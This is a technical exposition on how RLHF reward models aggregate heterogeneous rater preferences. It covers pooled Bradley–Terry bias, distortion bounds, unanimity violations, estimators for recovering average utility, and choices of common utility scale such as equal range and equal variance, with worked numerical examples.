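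The error is much larger when raters want opposite things. In an example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of raters gain 1 from an output compared with a default answer, and 30 per cent lose 5. The average is $0.7\times 1 - 0.3\times 5 = -0.8$, so a developer who wants to maximise average utility should prefer the default. The pooled win rate of the output is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) = 0.7\times 0.731 + 0.3\times 0.007 \approx 0.514.$$

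The fitted reward must reproduce a win rate of 51.4 per cent, so it is about +0.055. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the output's odds relative to the default by about 1.12, whereas a reward of −0.8 would have cut them to a fifth.

If the 30 per cent lose 50 instead of 5, the average falls to −14.3, but the win rate only drops from 51.4 to 51.2 per cent. A rater who loses 5 already votes against the output more than 99 times in 100, so a larger loss can barely lower the win rate further. Once a group with a gain of 1 makes up more than about 68 per cent of the pool, the output wins however much everyone else loses.

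The same data could come from a population in which every rater gains 0.055, so the average gain is positive and the output would be the right choice. No method that uses only the pooled win rate can distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises for any choice curve that isn't a straight line.

The figure of −0.8 also assumes that one unit of choice noise is the same amount of utility for everybody, which is an interpersonal comparison. If the 30 per cent are just more careful readers, their 5 may represent no more harm than another person's 1. The average would then be $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and the positive reward would have the right sign. Pooled comparisons contain no evidence about which description is correct.

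### How firm preferences lose weight

Aouad and colleagues also give a formula for the weights that pooled training applies. They assume that each answer has a list of features, such as length or the number of warnings, and that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of these features. Rater $i$'s weights form a vector $\theta_i$, and the reward model fits a single vector $\hat\theta$. Let $X$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison. The fitted vector satisfies

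$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot\hat\theta)\,X\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot\theta_i)\,X\big].$$

If $X$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma turns each expectation of this form into $\mathbb{E}_X[\sigma'(X\cdot\theta)]$ times the covariance matrix of $X$ times $\theta$. The covariance matrix appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

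$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X\cdot\theta_i)\big].$$

The derivative $\sigma'$ equals $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. It is 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to choose either answer, and close to zero when the rater is almost certain to choose one of them. Raters with firm preferences therefore get less weight than raters who waver.

With a single feature whose differences have variance 1, a rater with $\theta_i = 1$ gets a weight of about 0.207 and a rater with $\theta_i = -5$ gets about 0.075. If 70 per cent of raters have $\theta_i = 1$ and 30 per cent have $\theta_i = -5$, the two groups contribute +0.145 and −0.113 to the sum. The fitted reward therefore increases with the feature, even though the average $\theta_i$ is −0.8.

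Under Aouad and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, the raters who care most strongly still have influence in the limit, contrary to the paper's claim that they are ignored. As a rater's preferences get stronger, the weight on their reward vector shrinks towards zero, but the vector gets longer, and the product levels off at a fixed length. In the one-feature case, the product is 0.207 for a strength of 1, 0.376 for a strength of 5, and never more than 0.4. A rater with very strong preferences therefore has about as much influence as someone casting one vote.

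Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the extreme case in which raters make no random errors. If each rater's share of the labels is also the same for every pair, pooled training can be equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which one rater drawn at random decides every comparison. Equivalent here means that each rater's expected utility is the same under both, when the model uses the fitted scores to choose between two answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

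The Gaussian assumption simplifies the formula, but it may also make pooled training look better than it is. All the $w_i$ are positive, so the fitted reward is still a positively weighted sum of the raters' utilities. If those utilities are risk utilities, the fitted reward satisfies strong Pareto, and its only fault is that the weights depend on how firm each rater's preferences are. If all the raters have equally firm preferences, that fault disappears and the fitted reward points in the direction of the average. Real feature differences need not be Gaussian, and without that assumption the fitted reward can fail to be a positively weighted sum of the raters' utilities.

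### How much average utility the fit can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how bad the result can get. It defines a training method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population of raters that makes this ratio largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 3 may achieve only a third of it.

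Every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 in this analysis. The chance that rater $i$ chooses $y$ over $z$ is $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how consistently raters choose and is the same for everyone. Most of the bounds use the quantity

$$K(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is roughly $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. It is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point, where the rater is indifferent, divided by the average slope between there and the largest possible difference. A straight line would give a $K$ of 1.

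Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against the answers of any other permitted policy.

| | No limit on drift from the base model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | At most $K^2$; at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$ | Can grow exponentially in $\eta$ |
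| Nash learning | $K$ | $K$ |

If raters would choose their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1 per cent of comparisons, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and $K$ is about 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility. Without a drift limit, the guarantee for standard training is $1/K^2$, or about 18 per cent.

The proof for Nash learning uses the bend in the choice curve to bound win rates. One policy's average win rate over another exceeds one half by at most $\eta/4$ times the first policy's average utility minus $\eta/(4K)$ times the second's. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best permitted policy, so the bound can't be negative when the Nash policy is first and the best policy is second. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $K$ times the Nash policy's.

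No method can guarantee less than $K$ when there are many outputs and each rater supplies one comparison. Suppose 2.3 per cent of raters value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining raters value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With $\eta$ at 4.6, every pair of answers splits the pool evenly, so the special answer can't be identified from the data, even though its average utility is 0.023 and every other answer's is 0.0098. When each rater supplies more than one comparison, the same bound holds for any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other by majority vote.

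This example also shows a weakness of distortion as a measure. The ratio is 2.34, but the loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone's utilities were higher by 1, the same loss would give a ratio of 1.013. Unlike the ranking by Harsanyi's sum, distortion therefore depends on the zero points of the utility scales. It also depends on a common scale from 0 to 1 and a common $\eta$, so it requires the interpersonal comparisons that the data lack.

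Standard training does worse under a drift limit because the fit is most accurate for the pairs that raters see most often, but the policy may have to choose between answers they seldom compare. Suppose $\eta$ is still 4.6 and almost all comparisons involve an answer c.

| | Value to 96% of raters | Value to the other 4% | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
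| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

The reward model puts c far ahead of the others, and b slightly ahead of a. If the base model almost never produces c, and the drift limit lets the policy move freely between a and b but not to c, training shifts the policy towards b. The policy then delivers about a fifth of the utility that answer a would have given. With $\eta$ at 10, a similar example gives a ratio of 500, but such raters would choose their least favourite answer over their favourite only once in about 22,000 comparisons.

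If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, standard training has no finite bound. Gölz and colleagues point out that this matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' votes, because it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

All of these results are worst cases, and they may not be final. Gölz and colleagues leave open how standard training performs when the compared answers come from the base model itself. Oko and colleagues revisit the question in a 2026 paper whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Aouad and colleagues tested a more ordinary case by simulating users calibrated to real people, and found that standard reward learning disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12 per cent of comparisons.

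### Rewards that contradict every rater

If each answer's score can be fitted independently, the fit at least respects unanimous preferences between finished answers. If every rater prefers $y$ to $z$, then $y$ is more likely than $z$ to be preferred to any given alternative, so its Borda score is higher. A usable reward model can't fit each score independently, because it has to score answers that nobody has judged. Its scores all depend on the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

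Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is enough to break unanimity. They studied linear reward models, which take a fixed list of features for each answer and fit only the weights. With the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of others, the best-fitting linear reward can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the original proof but say it can be corrected and the result stands.

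Four answers with two features are enough for a violation. The following example is based on a construction in Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Two raters care only about clarity and a third cares only about caution. Each compares all six pairs of answers and never makes a mistake.

| Answer | Clarity | Caution | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
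| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0.39 |
| S | 10 | −2 | 0.84 |

All three raters prefer Q to P because Q is clearer and more cautious, but the reward model gives P the higher reward. The best-fitting weights are 0.006 for clarity and −0.386 for caution, so the model penalises caution even though no rater dislikes it.

The other five pairs cause this. In each, the raters vote two to one for the clearer answer, whether the gap in clarity is 1 or 10, so the size of the gap predicts the votes poorly. Caution falls in even steps from P to R to S, so a lack of caution happens to predict the majority's choices well, and the fitted reward penalizes caution. The unanimous pair pushes against this penalty, but P and Q have such similar features that getting their order wrong barely raises the loss.

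If the features measure the raters' risk utilities, this reward is a weighted sum in Harsanyi's sense. Pareto indifference holds, but the cautious rater has a negative weight. The error can be much worse on new answers. An answer that scores 5 on both features would get a reward of −1.9, far below P's, although every rater would prefer it to P by a wide margin.

A more flexible model can remove the violation in any particular instance, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that flexibility doesn't prevent violations in general. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, they construct a violation with $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, provided the parameters have suitable finite bounds.

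These theorems show that a violation is possible, but they don't show that it is common. They assume that the features stay fixed during training, but developers often train them together with the reward. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think their results matter most where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In that case, an answer that is better on all three can still get a lower reward.

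### Testing a trained reward for violations

A developer who has several raters' labels for each pair can check for this fault by counting how often the trained reward reverses or ties a unanimous pair. Nasipuri and colleagues define a unanimous pair as one in which every rater ranks the same answer higher. On a dataset with separate labels for each annotator, they compared an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit with a method designed to avoid such reversals. Their method had 16 per cent fewer violations, but that count also includes cases where the reward goes against a majority.

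Small panels often agree by chance. If raters in the wider population split evenly on a pair, three of them will all agree a quarter of the time, five about 6 per cent of the time and ten about 0.2 per cent. A reward that reverses the unanimous judgment of three people is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but the developer should investigate if it reverses the unanimous judgment of ten.

The pairs should include answers that the reward model didn't see in training, since the problem in the four-answer example is most harmful there. The developer can also create pairs by making a change to an existing answer that nobody could object to, such as correcting a wrong dose, and checking that the reward goes up. For a small set of answers with comparisons for every pair, it helps to fit free scores as well. If the free scores order a unanimous pair correctly and the reward model doesn't, the restriction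 on the model caused the error.

A reward that passes all of these checks may still violate unanimity over lotteries, as happened with the careless and careful raters. A developer who has measured each rater's risk utilities can test for this with a linear program. The program searches all pairs of lotteries in which every rater ranks the first at least as high as the second, and finds the pair that the reward misorders most badly. The size of that reversal is the $\varepsilon$ in Nascimento's bound.

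## Recovering average utility from rater data

To give raters equal weight, a developer needs their average utility for each output, or at least the ranking it implies. One anonymous comparison from each rater does not determine either. In the lopsided pool that the pooled fit got wrong, 70 per cent of raters gain 1 from an output and 30 per cent lose 5, for an average of −0.8. In an even pool, half of the raters gain 1.7 and half lose 1.5, for an average of 0.1. The output wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons in both pools.

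*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for continuous choice models such as Bradley–Terry. It also shows that no method that minimises an average loss can recover even the spread of raters' utilities from such data. The developer therefore has to assume something about the raters or collect more than one anonymous choice from each.

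### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the ordinary data and add an assumption. Write $y^+$ for the answer that a rater chose and $y^-$ for the one they rejected. Standard training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$. The sign estimator minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)\big]$$

instead. The best reward is then the one that puts the most recorded choices in the right order, and the size of the gap between two scores makes no difference. If each answer has a free score and every pair comes up equally often, this is the Kemeny rule from voting theory.

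This can recover the ranking by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are symmetric. Let $t$ be the average gap in utility between two answers, and let a particular rater's gap be $t+e$. Raters then choose the first answer in a share $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(t+e)]$ of the comparisons. Symmetry means that for every rater with a deviation of $e$ there is another with $-e$. Since $\sigma(e)+\sigma(-e)=1$, the share is exactly one half when $t$ is zero. It rises with $t$, so raters choose the first answer more than half of the time exactly when its average utility is higher. Ranking by average utility therefore agrees with the majority of choices on every pair, and no other ranking can agree with more of the choices.

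In an example adapted from the paper, half of the raters give clarity a weight of 2 and caution a weight of −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for clarity and 0 for caution. The raters who dislike caution have firmer preferences, so the pooled fit discounts them. With Gaussian features, it gives caution about 23 per cent as much weight as clarity. But raters in this pool prefer the clearer of any two answers more than half the time, so the sign estimator, which uses a different loss, correctly gives caution no weight.

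Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry condition for each answer separately, but the proof needs the gaps between answers' utilities to be symmetric. Suppose three equal groups value one answer at −1, 0 and 1 relative to its average, and another at 0, 1 and −1. Each list is symmetric, but the gaps are −1, −1 and 2. If the two averages are equal, the first answer wins only 47 per cent of comparisons instead of half. The gaps are symmetric in the Gaussian mixed logit, economists' standard model of varied tastes, in which raters' utilities follow a joint normal distribution.

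The sign estimator puts the output first in both pools because the output wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons in each. This is correct for the even pool, which is symmetric, but wrong for the lopsided pool, which is not. The two pools produce identical data, so the developer cannot check the symmetry assumption from the raters' choices. The assumption is least plausible for outputs that help most people a little and harm a few people badly.

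If utilities are linear in known features, the developer can detect this kind of harm by testing milder versions of the output. A version that goes a fifth of the way from the default to the output gives 70 per cent of the lopsided pool a gain of 0.2 and the others a loss of 1. It wins only 46.6 per cent of comparisons with the default, because the choice curve is almost straight near indifference, so the strength of raters' preferences still affects the win rate. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Fox and colleagues that average weights are identifiable when the data include such near-ties. The method fails if the harm appears only in the full version, as when a small overdose is harmless but a larger one is not.

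The sign estimator recovers the order of the answers but not the distances between them. With linear utilities, it also recovers the direction of the average weight vector, which is enough to rank lotteries. The developer can adjust for the missing scale by changing $\beta$. Minimizing the estimator's loss exactly is intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. Their error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

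Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility vector to each persona and treated the mean vector as the truth. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the fitted vector and the true mean from about 63° to 41°, and reduced disagreement over which answer was better from 12 to 8 per cent. When they multiplied the variance between personas by twelve, disagreement was 18 per cent for standard training and 11 per cent for the sign estimator.

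These personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can work despite some asymmetry. But two randomly chosen personas differed by only about 10 percentage points, on average, in their chance of preferring an answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about pools in which a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

### Response times

The next method also requires the time each rater took to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of two-way choices in psychology. In this model, the rater's evidence starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with a steady drift $v$ equal to the difference in utility between the two answers. The rater chooses the first answer when the evidence reaches a threshold $b$, and the second when it reaches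 $-b$. The probability of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model.

A strong preference produces a fast choice because a large drift reaches a threshold sooner. The average evidence at the moment of choice equals the drift multiplied by the average time, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b\,\tanh(bv)}{v}.$$

With $b$ at 1, a drift of 0.5 takes 0.92 units of time on average, and a drift of 2.5 takes 0.39. These are the drifts in the lopsided pool, where a gain of 1 corresponds to a drift of 0.5. The times distinguish the two pools:

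| Pool | Average gain | Share choosing the output | Average time when they choose it | Average time when they choose the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | −0.8 | 51.4% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Even | 0.1 | 51.4% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In the lopsided pool, the quick choices of the default come mostly from the people whom the output would harm.

For a single rater, the formula implies that the drift is $b$ times the average choice, coded as 1 or −1, divided by the average time. Applying the same calculation to a whole pool gives the wrong answer, because it weights each rater by the time they take and so favours the undecided. For the lopsided pool it gives a drift of about +0.04, when the true average is −0.4. Echenique and colleagues instead give each choice $z_i$ a weight that depends on its own time $t_i$:

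$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i).$$

For fast choices, $w_b(t)$ is close to $b/t - 1/b$. When $b = 1$, a choice made after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3, one made after 0.5 units gets about 1, and one made after 2 units gets 0.004. $w_b$ is provably the only smooth weighting whose expected result equals the rater's drift, whatever that drift is. The average is therefore correct for any mixture of raters, even a lopsided one.

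The developer also has to estimate the threshold $b$, which is how far the evidence has to move before a rater chooses. Very fast choices are rare, and how rare they are depends mainly on $b$. Echenique and colleagues average $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the response times $t$, with $\lambda$ large enough that only the fastest responses matter, and calculate $b$ from the result. This method relies on their assumption that every rater has the same threshold.

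If some raters are more cautious than others, the estimated threshold converges to the lowest in the pool. Suppose half of the raters have a threshold of 1, half have a threshold of 2, and none has a strong preference. The formula then puts the more cautious half's drift at only about a ninth of its true value. The developer can estimate separate thresholds for groups defined by a recorded attribute, such as task type, but not for individual raters, because one choice per rater is not enough.

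Reading time causes another difficulty, because the basic model starts the clock when the rater begins weighing the answers, and a rater may first need a minute to read two long ones. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave delays that vary at random for future work. For long answers, they suggest adding a feature to the utility model that captures how hard the pair is to compare. But such a feature enters the drift, so it pushes raters towards one answer instead of accounting for the delay that slow reading adds to both choices.

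Thinking time, like choice frequency, may depend on how easy an error is to notice. A rater who spots a spelling mistake faster than a wrong dose would appear to care more about the spelling.

In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the error of the response-time estimate kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the standard fit levelled off. The results were only moderately worse when the threshold had to be estimated. The test on human data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller immediate reward and a larger one delayed by 1 to 365 days. The target was the average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each person. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity with the target of about 0.998, where 1 means the same direction, and the standard fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to angles from the target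 of about 3.6 degrees for the response-time estimate and 6.5 degrees for the standard fit.

The improvement is real but small, since the standard fit was already close. The task was much simpler than judging two pages of text. The target also relies on a shared threshold, because each person's fit measures their preferences in units of their own choice noise. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times.

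### Two comparisons, or a choice from three

If the developer can link two choices to the same person, even anonymously, it can tell whether raters disagree. If everyone gained 0.055 from the output, it would again win 51.4 per cent of comparisons, but only 26.4 per cent of raters would choose it twice. In the lopsided pool, 37.4 per cent would choose it twice, because each rater's two choices tend to match.

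Shirali and colleagues use linked choices to correct the standard fit. Let $m$ be the average utility gap between two answers and $V$ the variance of that gap across raters. The share of choices that the first answer wins is then approximately

$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V,$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training in effect sets $V$ to zero. To estimate $V$ without asking anyone the same question twice, they train a second model to predict both choices of a rater who has judged two different pairs.

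The correction allows for how widely raters' utilities vary but not for which way they are skewed. In both the even pool and the lopsided pool, 37.4 per cent of raters would choose the output twice. Starting from equal rewards, the corrected fit gives an average gain of about 0.1 for both pools, which is right for the even pool but has the wrong sign for the lopsided one. Therefore, two answers about the same pair do not identify average utility either, unless the developer can assume more about the raters.

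One such assumption is that utilities are linear in known features. Each rater then applies the same weights to every pair of answers, so a second comparison shows which tastes go together, such as a liking for brevity and a dislike of warnings. Halpern and colleagues credit two 2026 papers, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues, with showing that two comparisons per rater can identify the whole distribution of rater types in models of this kind, under mild structural conditions. The developer can then calculate average utility or apply a different rule. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half of the raters and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but a developer who multiplies utilities would prefer the first. With only one comparison per rater, the developer would have no basis for that choice, because an indifferent pool of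 raters would look the same as an evenly split one.

Asking raters to pick the best of three answers is another way to get more information. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. They split evenly on every pair, as they would if they were all indifferent and chose at random. But when asked for the best of the three, none of the divided raters pick B, while a third of the indifferent raters do. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three questions make an underlying utility model almost completely identifiable, again under structural conditions.

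### Panels and the cost of consistency

A developer with a larger budget can ask one rater of every type to judge each pair. Shirali and colleagues study what this makes possible for direct alignment methods, which fit the policy to raters' choices without a separate reward model. The most widely used of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. It then adjusts the policy until those rewards best explain the choices.

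They find a method that is consistent, meaning that with enough data it reaches the policy that is best for average utility. It uses only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. If $\Delta_u$ is the gain to type $u$ from the first answer, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the first})}{P(\text{all choose the second})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big).$$

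We can therefore infer the sum of the raters' gains from the odds among unanimous verdicts. A representative panel of ten from the lopsided pool has seven members who gain 1 and three who lose 5, so the sum is −8. When the panel is unanimous, it is about 3,000 times more likely to choose the default than the alternative, and the default is the right answer. But the panel is unanimous only about once in 10,000 attempts, so each usable record requires about 100,000 individual judgments.

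Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any consistent loss for direct alignment must discard every pair on which the panel disagrees. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the base model give them. A developer can use a consistent loss and discard most of the data, keep the data and accept a biased policy, or give up direct training.

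In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length texts, the panel method raised agreement with the true average from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO and from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for an ordinary reward model. The comparison overstates the panel method's advantage, because the experimenters redrew the three raters' choices for each pair until all three agreed and did not count the discarded judgments.

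### A separate reward model for each rater

As a practical method, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model to each type of rater, averaging the models' scores and using the average to relabel the dataset. The developer can then train the policy directly on the new labels. This method uses every comparison and is consistent if the separate fits are, but the developer has to train and store several models. Park and colleagues proposed an early version in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024).

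Fitting a separate model for each rater requires many comparisons from each one. Developers can reduce the number by grouping similar raters or by describing each rater with a few numbers in a shared model. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, each persona judged five pairs at a time. Sorting the personas into two groups improved on the pooled fit, but results were worse with three or five groups, either because each group had too little data or because the sorting algorithm settled on a poor solution. The sign estimator, which ignored who had made each choice, did better than any of these groupings.

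Raters with very strong preferences are the hardest to measure, even though they can dominate the average. If a rater loses 5 units of utility from an output, there is an 87 per cent chance that they never choose it in 20 comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit then estimates the loss as infinite. Developers usually prevent this by penalising large scores, but the size of the penalty determines how much the strongest preferences count.

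Separate models also let the developer combine scores in other ways, such as taking the lowest score. Shirali and colleagues argue that raters' choices do not support most of these alternatives, because moving the arbitrary zero point of one rater's scores can change which rater has the lowest score for an output. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the data. This result supports Harsanyi's formula without using lotteries, but like his theorem, it does not determine the weights.

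All of these methods still presuppose a common unit, whether of choice noise or of drift.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign estimator | One anonymous comparison per rater | Gaps in utility vary symmetrically around their average | Ignores a minority with much more at stake; recovers order but not distances |
| Response times | One anonymous comparison per rater, with its time | Drift-diffusion model; the same threshold for everyone | Cautious raters lose influence; reading time distorts the estimate |
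| Variance correction | Two linked comparisons per rater | Utilities are not strongly skewed | Can get the sign of the average wrong in a lopsided pool |
| Estimating the distribution of types | Two linked comparisons per rater | Utilities are linear in known features | Gives the wrong types if the features omit what raters care about |
| Best-of-three questions | One choice from three answers per rater | A structured model of how utilities vary together | Misreads the pattern of choices if the model is wrong |
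| Unanimous panels | A judgment from every type on every pair | Known types; Bradley–Terry choices | Discards nearly all the data when types disagree |
| Separate reward models | Many comparisons per rater or type | Each rater's choices fit the model | Strong preferences are hard to measure; small samples give noisy fits |

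## Setting the common scale and the weights

A weighted sum needs a scale and a weight for each rater, but these are a single choice, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Giving every rater equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scales. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, either A or B could come out ahead, depending on the unit of Ana's scale. The result depends on the exchange rate between the raters, which is how much Ben has to gain to make up for a given loss to Ana.

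### Weights that depend on the utilities

Sen objected that a rule is not utilitarian if its weights depend on the utilities they multiply. D'Aspremont and Mongin answer this objection with their version of the theorem, in which preferences stay fixed and only the utility numbers vary. Its symmetry condition, anonymity, requires that swapping people's numbers leaves the result equally good. A lottery worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben must then tie with one worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, which is possible only if their weights are equal.

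D'Aspremont and Mongin say that, from an ethical point of view, the restated theorem does no better and no worse than existing axiomatic characterisations of utilitarianism. It also presupposes a common unit.

A developer who has only the raters' rankings of lotteries must construct a common unit of utility from those rankings. Each rater's weight then depends on that rater's utilities, as Sen complained. The developer can answer that dividing by a rater's range, for example, measures utility rather than weighting it, but must then accept that the distance from worst to best is equally large for everyone.

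### Equal range, equal variance and equal choice noise

Equal range gives every rater a scale from 0 for the worst output to 1 for the best. Economists call summing these rescaled utilities relative utilitarianism, and Dhillon and Mertens published axioms for it in 1999. Equal variance divides each rater's utilities by their standard deviation over the set of outputs. The variance is half the average squared gap in utility between two randomly drawn outputs, so this method makes the typical gap equally large for everyone. Equal choice noise keeps the unit of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a utility gap of 1 means the rater picks the better output 73 per cent of the time.

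The methods can disagree even in a small case. Two new raters, Hana and Ivo, have the following risk utilities for four outputs. In the last two rows, which assume that the noise disturbs risk utility itself, one rater picks their favourite over D 95 per cent of the time and the other 73 per cent of the time.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
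| Sum, equal range | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sum, equal variance | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Sum, equal variance without D | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.12 | – |
| Sum, equal choice noise, Hana more consistent | 2.94 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sum, equal choice noise, Ivo more consistent | 1.00 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 0 |

B ranks first under equal range, but A ranks first under equal variance. Three of Hana's four values lie close together, so her standard deviation is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for Ivo. Equalising the variances therefore multiplies her utilities by 2.38 and his by 2. A beats B whenever Hana's multiplier is more than about 11 per cent larger than Ivo's, and here it is 19 per cent larger.

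Neither rater prefers D to anything, but deleting it shrinks Hana's advantage to 5 per cent, and B then wins under equal variance. Adding an answer can also make B win. If the set contains D and a paraphrase of A that both raters value exactly as they value A, B scores 2.25 and A scores 2.11, so A loses because it has a copy. A developer can prevent copies from changing the result by calculating the variance over the base model's probability distribution, provided the copies share A's probability. The probability of D would still affect the choice between A and B.

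Neither copies nor D affect equal range, but a single extreme output can. Suppose the model could also give an answer E, worth 0 to Hana and −0.5 to Ivo. Ivo's range grows to 1.5, so each of his gains shrinks by a third on the new scale. A now scores 1.33 and B 1.10. Ivo loses influence over the choice between A and B because he strongly dislikes E, an answer nobody wants.

A scale set by equal choice noise depends on how consistently each rater chooses, not on which other outputs are in the set. Hana can therefore gain influence by being more attentive than Ivo, even if what each of them has at stake stays the same.

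### An argument for equal range from symmetry

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* supports equal range with axioms. The social ranking must follow expected utility, satisfy strong Pareto and stay the same if raters exchange preferences. It may depend on the menu (the set of outputs on offer), but not on preferences over outputs outside it. Adding or removing an output must not change how the others rank if each rater finds it exactly as good as some lottery over those others. The lottery may differ between raters. If there are at least $2n+4$ possible outputs for $n$ raters, only the equal-range sum over the menu satisfies all the axioms.

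The core of the proof is easy to follow for Hana and Ivo.

1. Start with a menu of A and C. A is best for Hana and worst for Ivo, and C is the reverse. Only the names of the raters and the labels of the outputs distinguish the two, so A and C must tie.
2. Add B and D. Both are comparable to the menu. Hana, for example, finds B exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. The tie therefore remains.
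3. Hana prefers B to C and Ivo is indifferent between them, so strong Pareto puts B above C, and hence also above A.

Equal variance violates the axiom about comparable outputs, because deleting D reverses the order of A and B even though D is comparable to the other three. No lottery over the other outputs is as bad for Ivo as E, so E is not comparable and the axioms allow it to change the ranking.

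The interpersonal comparison enters at the first step. Hana's and Ivo's rankings of lotteries over A and C are mirror images, but their situations are not symmetrical if A would spare Hana a serious illness and C would give Ivo a nicer font. In an example by Pearce in the same paper, four of five children prefer option x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and survives only under y. If x and y are the only options, equal range gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1.

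The paper's other main theorem avoids this by fixing each person's scale over every alternative that could arise in the setting, including those not available in the current choice. If the setting includes cases in which one of the other four children dies, an extra toy covers only a tiny part of each child's range, and option y wins by nearly 5 to 4. Someone must still decide which alternatives belong to the setting.

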